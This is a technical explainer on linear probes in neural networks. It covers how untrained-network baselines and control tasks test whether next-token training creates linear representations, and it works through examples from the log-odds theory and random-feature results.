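# Linear probes on untrained networks and control tasks as tests of whether training creates linear representations

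## Linear probes, untrained networks and the claim under test

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to predict a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. The network stays frozen. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, the property is linearly decodable from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent.

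Probe scores supply much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a model to predict the next token promotes linear representations of concepts, through the softmax and its log-odds. Probe results are harder to use as evidence for this theory because a linear probe can often predict a property from a network whose weights are still random, and can sometimes learn labels that an experimenter assigned at random.

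### From tokens to a next-token probability

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in an embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary item. The row is a vector: a few hundred numbers in small models, several thousand in large ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a series of additions. At layer ℓ the vector h for a given position changes by

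h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention output is a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from this position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention can bring information about "keys" into the vector at "cabinet". The feed-forward block uses only the vector at one position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because every layer adds to it. An intermediate layer is any layer between the input embeddings and the final vector.

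After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector (the context embedding) and takes its dot product with one unembedding vector for each possible next token. Each product is a logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "are" has a logit of 3 and "is" a logit of 2, then "are" is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as "is", whatever the other logits are. The logarithm of that ratio, called the softmax log-odds, equals the difference between the two logits, which is 1 here.

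Training adjusts all these matrices by gradient descent to raise the probability of the token that came next. Before training they hold random numbers, but the network does the same computation, turning tokens into vectors, adding to them at each layer and applying a softmax at the end.

A model's output doesn't always show what information its vectors contain. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to Pythia-1B, a small open language model, after 1,000 steps of training. The final vector produced a higher logit for the incorrect "is" than for "are". When the researchers multiplied the same vector by the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" had the higher logit. One reason to use a probe is that it bypasses the unembedding matrix. It can also be applied at any layer.

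### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its usual form. A researcher runs the frozen network on labelled inputs, saves the vector h at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier softmax(Wh + b), training only the matrix W and the vector b. Minimising the cross-entropy of a linear softmax classifier is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training the probe does not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model.

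With two classes, the softmax reduces to one score, s = w·h + b, and a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In this example, the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the vectors have two coordinates. The fit starts from w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so p is 0.5 for every vector. It uses one plural training vector, (1.0, 0.2), and one singular, (0.2, 0.8). For each vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The two gradients are (−0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), and their average is (−0.2, 0.15). A step of size 1 against the average gradient moves w to (0.2, −0.15) and leaves b at 0. The probability of "plural" rises to 0.54 for the plural vector and falls to 0.48 for the singular one.

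Suppose that many such steps on a larger training set end at w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Scoring then uses vectors that played no part in the fit:

| Held-out vector | True class | Score s | p(plural) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.4) | plural | 1.5 | 0.82 | plural |
| (0.5, 0.9) | plural | −0.4 | 0.40 | singular |
| (0.3, 0.9) | singular | −0.8 | 0.31 | singular |
| (0.1, 0.2) | singular | −0.5 | 0.38 | singular |

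Three of the four predictions are right, so the accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A real test set has hundreds or thousands of items. For a numerical property such as latitude, the probe is a regression, usually scored by R², the share of the property's variance that the probe predicts.

The held-out data matter because real vectors have so many coordinates. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many features can overfit, and that its measurements would mean nothing if it could fit random labels. Testing on held-out data can show that a probe has memorised individual examples, but not that it has memorised words that also appear in the test set.

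### Three claims behind one score

Say the accuracy had been 0.95. People have used a number like that to support at least three different statements.

The weakest claim is that the property can be read linearly, meaning that some w and b predict it well from these vectors. A good held-out score establishes this directly for the case tested. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim is definitely true or false only once someone specifies the model, layer, property and data, since a property may be linear at one layer and not at another. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that no linear function can extract.

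A stronger claim, which does not follow from the first, is that the network organises its vectors along a direction for the property. For example, vectors might have 1,000 coordinates, where the first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the other 999 vary just as much but are unrelated to grammatical number. A probe that puts all its weight on the first coordinate is right every time, yet grammatical number accounts for only a thousandth of the variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) draw this distinction for vision models in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They describe two cases in which a probe can be highly accurate. In one, the vectors lie close to a flat sheet and vary mostly along the directions of the probed properties. In the other, the properties are still linearly readable, but the sheet bends through many further dimensions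 that the probe does not use.

The third claim is that next-token training caused the network to have this direction. A probe fitted to the trained network contains no information about how the direction got there. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the related point that successful probes are largely descriptive and do not explain why linear decodability arises. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) call information "decodable" when a probe can extract it from a frozen pretrained model. They call it "emergent" from pretraining only if, among other conditions, the score is higher than that of a random network with the same architecture.

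A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property to produce its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the network and finds only a correlation between the vectors and the property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, therefore separates decodability from steerability, which requires that shifting a vector along the probe's direction changes the model's actions accordingly. Use matters less to the theory tested here, which is about how linear structure forms.

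### Why the third claim needs a network without the training

A probe's score on a trained network can have several sources. The tokens may reveal the property before any layer processes them. The architecture may map the input to many non-linear features, some of which happen to correlate with the property even when the weights are random. The probe also learns from its own labelled examples. Training the network may contribute too, but a single score does not separate these sources. Isolating the contribution of training requires removing the training while keeping the other sources in place.

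Sometimes nothing is left. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, a linear probe on the language model Qwen3-4B detected the presence of a fault with an accuracy of 0.83. The same architecture with untrained weights gave 0.84, and simple statistics of the raw signal, with no network at all, gave 0.83. The first claim is true here and the third has no support. (When asked outright, the model answered correctly only 37% of the time, below chance, so a readable property need not show in behaviour either.)

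More often, the comparison changes the size of the finding. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested eight pretrained language models for two properties of geometric-constraint problems, labelled P1 and P2. Both looked highly decodable in the trained models, but one could not tell from those scores how much pretraining had contributed to each. Compared with randomly initialised versions of the models, pretraining raised the P1 score by 0.174 to 0.220 and the P2 score by only 0.041 to 0.051. The untrained networks already scored 0.676 to 0.690 on P2, compared with 0.718 to 0.739 for the trained ones.

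Griffiths and Musolesi found a clearer contribution from pretraining. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested whether the frozen layers helped locate answers to questions such as who did what to whom. The overlap between predicted and correct answers, measured by the F1 score, was 24 to 26% with random layers and 36 to 45% with pretrained ones. They kept training the token embeddings along with the linear output layer, so this was a looser test than a pure linear probe. But the same parts were trainable in both conditions, so the gap of 12 to 19 points reflects the pretrained weights.

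The effect has been known since linear probes were introduced. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small image classifier before training it, and the probes' error in recognising handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the random layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. For AI interpretability, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised network as well, and checking whether the trained network does better than the randomised one, not just better than guessing.

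Random weights remove the effects of the training data, the next-token objective and gradient descent all at once, so a gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks shows that training mattered, but not that the softmax was responsible. Equal scores count against the idea that training made the property readable, but training may still have moved the property from a minor direction to a dominant one. Probe accuracy is not a suitable test of this second claim.

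### Changing the network and changing the labels

A comparison with an untrained network uses the same inputs, labels and kind of probe, but replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in specified parts. The difference in score estimates how much training improved the probe's ability to read the property.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which keep the network unchanged but replace the real labels with random ones. Each word type usually gets one fixed label, so every occurrence of "keys" might be labelled a verb. A probe can succeed on a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between real and control accuracy, called selectivity, therefore indicates how much of the real accuracy could come from memorising words.

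Hewitt and Liang present control tasks and comparisons with untrained networks as complementary, and neither can replace the other. A probe might do badly on the control task, which suggests it is not just memorising words, and still score equally well on the real task with trained and untrained networks.

A test of the third claim can then proceed in this order:

1. State the prediction: which property, at which layer, on which inputs, and what the theory says training should change there. A theory about the final vector does not automatically make a prediction about layer 12.
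2. Choose the comparisons before seeing the scores. He and colleagues, for instance, used a probe at training step 0 to find what was decodable before training, one on the prompt tokens alone to see whether surface features sufficed, and one on random numbers to check whether the classifier could fit unrelated inputs.
3. Fit the probes in the same way on every network, and score them on the same held-out items.
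4. Test the difference between trained and untrained scores, with several random draws of the weights, since a single draw may be lucky or unlucky.
5. If a difference remains, measure how much of the vectors' variance the property explains, and run experiments that alter the training objective or the output layer. Only these can connect the difference to the softmax.

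## What the log-odds explanation proves, and for which vectors

The log-odds explanation starts from an identity that holds for any network with a softmax output, trained or untrained. Write f(x) for the context embedding of a text x, and g(y) for the unembedding of a token y. Each logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the log-odds of two tokens are the difference of their logits, so

ln [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g(y₁) − f(x)·g(y₀) = f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₀)].

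The log-odds equal the dot product of the context embedding with the difference vector of the two tokens. Suppose "The ruler of the kingdom is a" has the context embedding (1, 2) and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Token | Unembedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.68 |
| queen | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| man | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| woman | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.02 |

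Both "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" give the difference vector (1, 0). Its dot product with (1, 2) is 1, so both pairs have log-odds of 1 in favour of the male word.

Parallel difference vectors therefore produce matching log-odds. The explanation needs the converse, that matching log-odds imply parallel difference vectors, and a single context is not enough to show this. If the unembedding of "king" were (−1.5, 2.5), its logit would still be 3.5, but "king" minus "queen" would be (−1, 1), which is not parallel to (1, 0). In a second context, with embedding (1, −1), the log-odds would then be −2 for "king" against "queen" and 1 for "man" against "woman". If the log-odds of the two pairs agree in both contexts, the difference vectors must be equal, because a vector in the plane is determined by its dot products with two non-parallel embeddings.

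### What matching log-odds imply

Jiang and colleagues build a simplified model of language in which log-odds do agree across many contexts. It has m binary concepts, and each combination of their values corresponds to one token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the next word as royal but leaves its gender open. With three concepts there are 8 tokens and 27 kinds of context, since each concept can be on, off or open in a context. The probability of the next token depends only on which concepts the context fixes and the values it gives them.

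In this model, a concept has a linear representation in the unembeddings if all its difference vectors point in the same direction. With three concepts, gender has four difference vectors, one for each setting of the other two, and the cosine between any two of them (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) must be 1. The same definition applies to context embeddings.

Their Theorem 3 concerns the contexts that do not determine whether a given concept is on or off. Suppose that in all of these contexts the model assigns the same log-odds to every pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, and that these log-odds match the concept's overall frequency. For example, if the concept is on 75% of the time, the log-odds of "on" against "off" are ln 3, or about 1.1. Under these assumptions, the difference vectors are parallel after projection onto the space spanned by the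 context embeddings. The proof extends the two-context example above. For any given context embedding, all the difference vectors have the same dot product with it. These dot products determine each vector's projection, so the projections are equal.

The condition on the log-odds holds if the concepts are statistically independent and the model has learned the right probabilities. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that if a concept depends directly on n others, its projected difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. This subspace is a single line when n is 0, but when n is 10 the bound is 1,024 dimensions. That is more than a small language model's vectors have, so it doesn't restrict them.

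The projection also removes a lot. When a context determines the gender of the next word, half the tokens have zero probability and the log-odds are infinite. No finite vectors can produce infinite log-odds, so the theorem excludes these contexts, even though they are the ones where gender matters most for predicting the next token. If a concept is on exactly half the time, its log-odds are zero in every context that leaves it open, so the projected difference vectors are all zero and only trivially parallel.

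### What the next-token probabilities leave undetermined

Even a perfect fit to the data cannot make the whole vectors parallel, beyond this projection, because very different vectors can produce the same probabilities. Xiong (2026) notes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that applying an invertible matrix to all unembeddings and the inverse of its transpose to all context embeddings leaves every next-token probability unchanged. For example, suppose two difference vectors between unembeddings are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), with a cosine of 0.5. Multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every context embedding by ten preserves all the dot products but raises the cosine to 0.985. Exactly parallel vectors remain parallel under any such change, but a cosine below 1 can go up or down while the loss stays the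 same.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models give the same next-token probabilities if and only if invertible linear maps relate the parts of their context embeddings and unembeddings that affect the dot products. The remaining parts can differ in any way. For instance, if all context embeddings lie in a plane, the component of an unembedding perpendicular to that plane never affects an output.

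It follows that some linear properties hold in all of these models or in none. One is parallelism within the part that affects the output. For example, the differences "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest" are parallel there if and only if the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. Another, under conditions on the subspaces involved, is a form of linear probing. Marconato and colleagues give the example of appending the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. The model has this property if a linear probe on the vector for the text alone reproduces the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model gives after the question.

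The theorem shows that a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that have learned the same distribution, so it does not establish that any model has the property. It also does not apply to untrained networks, whose output distribution is different. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel differences across the main directions of the whole space, which equal probabilities do not guarantee. Some other cause must favour models with this structure, and they suggest the number of dimensions, the architecture or the training algorithm.

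### How gradient descent can align the difference vectors

The main contribution of Jiang and colleagues is an argument about the training algorithm, and it uses the contexts that Theorem 3 leaves out. Consider two contexts. One fixes a concept as on and has the embedding f₁, the other fixes it as off and has the embedding f₀, and both leave everything else open. Let Δ be the difference vector of one token pair, "on" minus "off". The part of the training problem that they study has the loss

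exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀), summed over all token pairs for the concept.

Each term is the ratio of the wrong token's probability to the right token's, and its target value is zero. No finite Δ makes it zero, so gradient descent lengthens Δ for as long as training continues. In Theorem 4 the context embeddings are fixed, so the classification problem is the same for every token pair: separating f₁ from f₀. An earlier result in optimisation theory shows that gradient descent on such a loss converges in direction to the separator with the largest margin. All pairs have the same separator, so the cosines between their difference vectors approach 1.

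A simple case shows how fast this happens. Let f₁, f₀ and all the starting difference vectors have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. Each step of gradient descent then adds the same multiple of f₁ − f₀ to every difference vector. Once these multiples add up to s, the cosine between any two difference vectors is 2s²/(1 + 2s²). With a step size of 0.1, s grows by 0.1·e^(−s) at each step:

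| Steps | s | Cosine between difference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 17 | 1 | 0.67 |
| about 190 | 3 | 0.95 |
| about 1,470 | 5 | 0.98 |

The random starting vectors are still there after 1,470 steps, but the shared component has outgrown them.

In Theorem 5, the context embeddings are also trained. The token difference vectors then align with one another and with the context difference f₁ − f₀. Jiang and colleagues assume here that the token difference vectors and the two context embeddings start out perpendicular to each other and equal in length. They note that random Gaussian vectors in many dimensions come close to this. The cosine between two independent random vectors with d coordinates has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096.

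The proof assumes that the cosines are zero before training. This assumption is reasonable for a table of random numbers, but in an untrained transformer, two sentences that share tokens also share parts of their vectors. If one word marks a concept in every sentence, swapping that word may shift all the context embeddings in a similar direction before any training. Anyone comparing trained and untrained networks therefore needs to measure the starting cosines of the real architecture.

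### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the full training problem on artificial data. They generated random networks of dependent concepts, sampled combinations of values, hid some of the values in each, and trained a softmax model to predict the complete combination from what remained. Each context and each token had its own freely trainable vector, with as many coordinates as there were concepts. For three to seven concepts, the average cosines lay between 0.971 and 0.997. They fell when the training data left out some contexts or tokens:

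| Simulation | Among token differences | Among context differences | Between token and context differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, complete data | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, complete data | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

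In the simulations with complete data, the vectors aligned even when they could not meet Theorem 5's starting condition. With three concepts, that condition involves six perpendicular vectors, but a three-dimensional space has room for only three. The perpendicular start therefore seems to be a convenience for the proof and not a requirement for alignment.

The last two rows are closer to real language, which has no word for most combinations of concepts. The alignment of context differences drops most in these rows, which matters for probes because they take context embeddings as input, not unembeddings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger problems may have needed more training, or that the extra zero probabilities may have weakened the alignment.

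In Meta's language model LLaMA-2, the pattern was similar but much weaker. For 27 concepts, such as male and female or singular and plural, token differences were clearly aligned within a concept and nearly perpendicular between concepts. To test whether token and context differences match, Jiang and colleagues used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two ("... because he was so weak" and "... because he was so heavy"). They compared the context difference of each pair with the token difference of the words that changed. The average cosine was 0.042 when the two differences came from the same pair and 0.011 when they came from different pairs. The highest values were 0.161 and 0.081, respectively.

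Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support for the theory, and attribute the low values to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. The difference between matching and non-matching pairs does go the way they predicted. But a cosine of 0.042 means that one direction accounts for about 0.2% of the other vector's squared length, so nearly all of the context difference lies in other directions. The comparison is also made within one trained model, so it does not measure how much of the alignment is due to training.

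### Why the results stop at the final vector

This theory treats each context embedding as an entry in a lookup table, so training can move the vector of one context without moving any other. A transformer instead computes that vector through dozens of layers, with weights shared across contexts. As Lee and colleagues point out, the guarantees therefore cover only the last layer, and no one has proved that they extend to intermediate layers.

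Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, a probe on a seven-layer model of the board game Othello distinguished the player's own discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. In a 28-layer language model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the fifteenth layer. But several of the clearest non-linear structures appeared in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem.

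Linearity at the end does not force linearity earlier. Suppose a model has to flag errors of agreement between subject and verb. At an intermediate layer, the first coordinate is 1 if the subject is plural and the second is 1 if the verb is plural. There is an error when exactly one of them is 1. A later feed-forward block adds max(0, a + b − 1) to the third coordinate, where a and b are the first two:

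| Subject | Verb | Intermediate vector | Final vector | a + b − 2 × third coordinate | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |
| plural | singular | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| singular | plural | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| plural | plural | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | no |

On the final vector, the direction (1, 1, −2) separates errors from correct sentences, and an unembedding difference along that direction gives the right log-odds when a constant offset is added. But no linear probe on the intermediate vector classifies more than three of the four cases correctly. The next-token loss of such a model can still be arbitrarily low.

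The same point follows from the sum that makes up the residual stream. Leaving the last normalisation aside, the final vector is the vector at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add, so

log-odds = h(ℓ)·Δ + (later additions)·Δ.

The loss constrains only the total. If all later operations were linear, a linear readout of the final vector would also be a linear readout of h(ℓ), and the guarantee would apply to earlier layers too. But the attention weights and the non-linear step in each feed-forward block make the later operations non-linear. A guarantee for earlier layers would need another source, such as the architecture.

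Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory that covers intermediate layers but makes other simplifications. They study linear networks trained with squared error on data with two concepts, and follow the cosine between a concept's difference vectors through training. In a network with one hidden layer, the final cosine lies between the cosine in the inputs and the cosine in the targets. For example, 0.33 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets lead to 0.67. Perfect alignment requires perfectly aligned inputs or targets. Yang and colleagues note that next-token targets can be imperfectly aligned, because the next token is drawn at random from a distribution. The scale of the initial weights does not affect the final cosine, but smaller initial weights allow a higher peak during training.

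In deeper networks of this kind, alignment changes steadily from the inputs to the last layer. If a network has four hidden layers and the cosine is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.9 in the last layer, it would be 0.68 in the second layer. Intermediate layers therefore have some alignment, but the last layer has the most whenever training has raised its cosine above that of the inputs. This does not explain the peaks in the middle layers of language models, though most of those peaks are in probing and steering results rather than in alignment.

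Yang and colleagues proved that two common kinds of non-linear step weaken alignment in very wide networks. They then removed the non-linear step from one feed-forward block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google. Alignment in the final residual stream rose for all 18 translation concepts they tested, and probes generalised about one percentage point better on average.

### A perfect probe without a shared direction

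A linear probe can fit a concept perfectly even when the cosines between that concept's difference vectors average close to zero. For example, suppose we draw a random 16-dimensional vector for each of the eight combinations of three binary concepts, such as plural, past tense and negation. Any linear structure in these vectors is due to chance.

A linear probe still separates every concept perfectly. Eight random vectors in 16 dimensions are linearly independent, so for any eight scores there is a w that produces them exactly. Scores of +1 for the four plural vectors and −1 for the four singular ones therefore give a probe that separates plural from singular. The same works for past tense, negation, and all 256 ways of assigning two labels to eight vectors.

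The difference vectors do not share a common direction, however. "Plural" has four, one for each combination of tense and negation, which makes six pairs. The cosine between the two vectors in each pair has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the average of the six cosines is usually within about 0.1 of zero.

Testing on held-out combinations reveals the difference. Fit the probe for "plural" on the four vectors without negation, and score it on the four with negation. If the eight vectors were exactly perpendicular, the simplest solution would be the sum of the two plural training vectors minus the two singular ones, and its score on each new vector would be exactly zero. With random vectors the scores scatter around zero, so the probe is right half the time on average. Compare a network that assigns one of three perpendicular directions to each concept and adds them up:

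| Measure | Eight random vectors | Three concept directions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy when training covers all eight combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Average cosine between difference vectors | about 0 | 1 |
| Probe accuracy on held-out combinations | about 50% | 100% |

A random test set would not reveal this. If each combination stood for hundreds of sentences whose vectors lay close together, all eight combinations would appear in both the training and the test data, and held-out accuracy would stay near 100%. The test set has to consist of combinations that were left out of training.

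Yang and colleagues give a formula for the error rate of a probe that is trained on a concept in one setting, such as sentences without negation, and tested on recentred vectors from another. The error rate is approximately Φ(−rα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the cosine between the two settings' difference vectors, and r is half the length of the new setting's difference vector divided by the spread of the vectors along the probe's direction. For r = 2, the error is 2% at a cosine of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.

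Real untrained networks are more orderly than eight independent draws, and random-feature theory better explains what probes can read from them. But the example still shows that high probe accuracy before training does not contradict the log-odds explanation, because that explanation is about parallel differences.

### What to expect before and after training

For comparisons between trained and untrained networks, the explanation leads to the following expectations:

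| Measurement | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines among a concept's token differences | near 0, with a spread of about 1/√d | well above the untrained value, 1 in the ideal case |
| Cosines among its context differences, final vector | near 0 for a lookup table; unknown for a transformer | well above the untrained value, 1 in the ideal case |
| Cosines between its token and context differences | near 0 | positive, 1 in the ideal case |
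| Probe accuracy on held-out combinations, final vector | near chance if the cosines are near 0 | high |
| Ordinary probe accuracy, final vector | no prediction; can be perfect | high |
| Any measurement at an intermediate layer | no prediction | no prediction |

Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, unrelated concepts have perpendicular difference vectors. Lee and colleagues recount later work which found that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with many dimensions. The vectors could therefore be nearly perpendicular without training, so this prediction is of little use for comparing trained networks with untrained ones.

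The strongest evidence against the log-odds explanation would be a network that predicts the next token well but whose difference vectors at the output are no more parallel than they were before training.

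## Why a linear probe can read a network with random weights

Only the weights of an untrained transformer are random. Every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector and passes through the same functions, so the network's internal vectors still depend on the text in a regular way. A linear probe can use this regularity by recognising individual words or by combining random functions of them. The probe may also have so many coordinates that it can fit almost any labels. Correcting for one of these effects can leave the others in place.

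### Word identity survives

Suppose an untrained network's embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with 768 coordinates, so that the cosines between them have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.036. A probe for "plural" is trained on the plurals "keys", "dogs" and "cats" and the singulars "key", "dog" and "cat". One simple choice for the probe's weight vector w is the sum of the three plural vectors minus the three singular ones. The score of "keys" is then the dot product of its vector with itself, which is 1, plus five small random terms.

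| Word | In the training data? | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, dogs, cats | yes | 1 | 0.08 |
| key, dog, cat | yes | −1 | 0.08 |
| cabinets | no | 0 | 0.09 |
| cabinet | no | 0 | 0.09 |

The probe classifies every occurrence of the six training words correctly, but its prediction for "cabinets" is no better than chance. Its direction is unrelated to grammatical number. If the labels had grouped "keys", "dog" and "cat" against the other three, the probe would have worked just as well.

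With more words, the random terms add up. At 200 words the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.5, and the simple sum misclassifies 2 or 3% of the words it was built from. A fitted probe does better because fitting can adjust w so that the random terms cancel. With up to 768 words it can fit any labels exactly, like the probe on eight random vectors in the previous section.

The residual stream carries this information upward, since the embedding remains one term of the sum at every later layer. Each feed-forward block adds a random function of the vector at the same position, which gives a probe another pattern that helps identify the word. Language models usually start with small weights, so attention spreads almost evenly over the words so far and outputs roughly the average of their transformed vectors. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" receives about a fifth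 of a transformed "keys" vector, which a probe can also learn to detect.

In principle, a transformer with random weights loses no information about the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer with randomly drawn weights gives any two different prompts different final vectors, with probability one. For a given pair of prompts, the distance between the two vectors is a smooth (analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, which a random draw will miss. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. The result also holds after any finite number of training steps.

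A network can give every text a distinct vector without making every property of the text linearly readable. In the agreement example of the previous section, the four intermediate vectors were all different, but no linear probe could pick out the errors. Nikolaou and colleagues had to use a search to recover a prompt from its vector. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order and, at each one, tries one vocabulary item after another until the network reproduces the observed vector.

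In at least one kind of network, neighbouring words are easier to identify before training than after it. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained classifiers to name a nearby word from a single internal vector, and the classifiers did best on the untrained network. (These classifiers had a hidden layer, so they were more flexible than linear probes.)

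This helped to explain why classifiers on the untrained network assigned parts of speech almost as well as those on a trained language model when given all the labelled sentences. With 1% of the sentences, the classifiers on the untrained network did worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman concluded that a classifier with plenty of data can memorise which tags go with which configurations of words. Cutting the labelled data exposes this memorisation, but a more direct remedy is to test the probe on words absent from its training data.

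### Random functions of the input

Recognising words does not account for everything that a probe can read from random weights. Return to the agreement example, where a and b mark a plural subject and a plural verb, and suppose a feed-forward block with random weights adds the feature r = max(0, 0.8a + 0.6b − 0.7). A probe can now detect the errors:

| Subject | Verb | Random feature r | Probe score a + b − 3r − 0.5 | Error? |
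|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| plural | singular | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| singular | plural | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| plural | plural | 0.7 | −0.6 | no |

Nobody chose the weights of r for this purpose. Any feature would work if the sum of its values in the first and last rows differs from the sum of its values in the two middle rows. Linear features never meet this condition, but many random non-linear features do.

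Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned this effect into a practical method of machine learning. In its general form, the method has three steps:

1. Draw K random weight vectors w₁, ..., w_K from some distribution p, without looking at the labels.
2. For each input x, compute K non-linear features φ(x; w₁), ..., φ(x; w_K). For example, each feature could be the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs.
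3. Leave the features fixed and fit only the coefficients α₁, ..., α_K, so that the sum of α_k·φ(x; w_k) predicts the label.

The last step is the same as fitting a linear probe to a frozen random network.

A follow-up paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, shows why the method works. Suppose the target f is a weighted sum over all possible features, not just the K that came up in the draw:

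f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w).

The condition on the right means that the target must not rely heavily on features that are rarely drawn. Multiplying and dividing by p(w) turns the integral into an expected value: f(x) is the mean of [α(w)/p(w)]·φ(x; w) over random draws of w. The average over K draws approximates this mean, and sampling errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of coefficients therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most

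(C/√K)·(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For a fixed C, the error goes to zero as the number of features grows. When the features are cosines, the condition on α excludes targets that oscillate too quickly as the input changes. With enough random features, a linear probe can therefore closely approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input.

At a fixed width, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. For 768 features and a 95% probability, the bound is about 0.12·C. If the labels are +1 and −1, this guarantees a useful approximation when C is 1. When C is 10, the bound is 1.2, which is larger than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Halving the bound takes four times as many features. The probe also has to find good coefficients from a finite number of labelled examples, m, which adds an error that shrinks as 1/√m.

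Experiments show the same dependence on the task. On a dataset of 32,000 items, Rahimi and Recht obtained an error of 14.9% with 500 random cosines, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel method. On a forest cover dataset, even 5,000 random cosines gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, random features could reach accuracy similar to that of features an algorithm selected using the labels, but more of them were needed. Few features are enough when the input is simple. In a simulation with two underlying variables, Kutluozen and colleagues could read both almost perfectly from about 100 random features.

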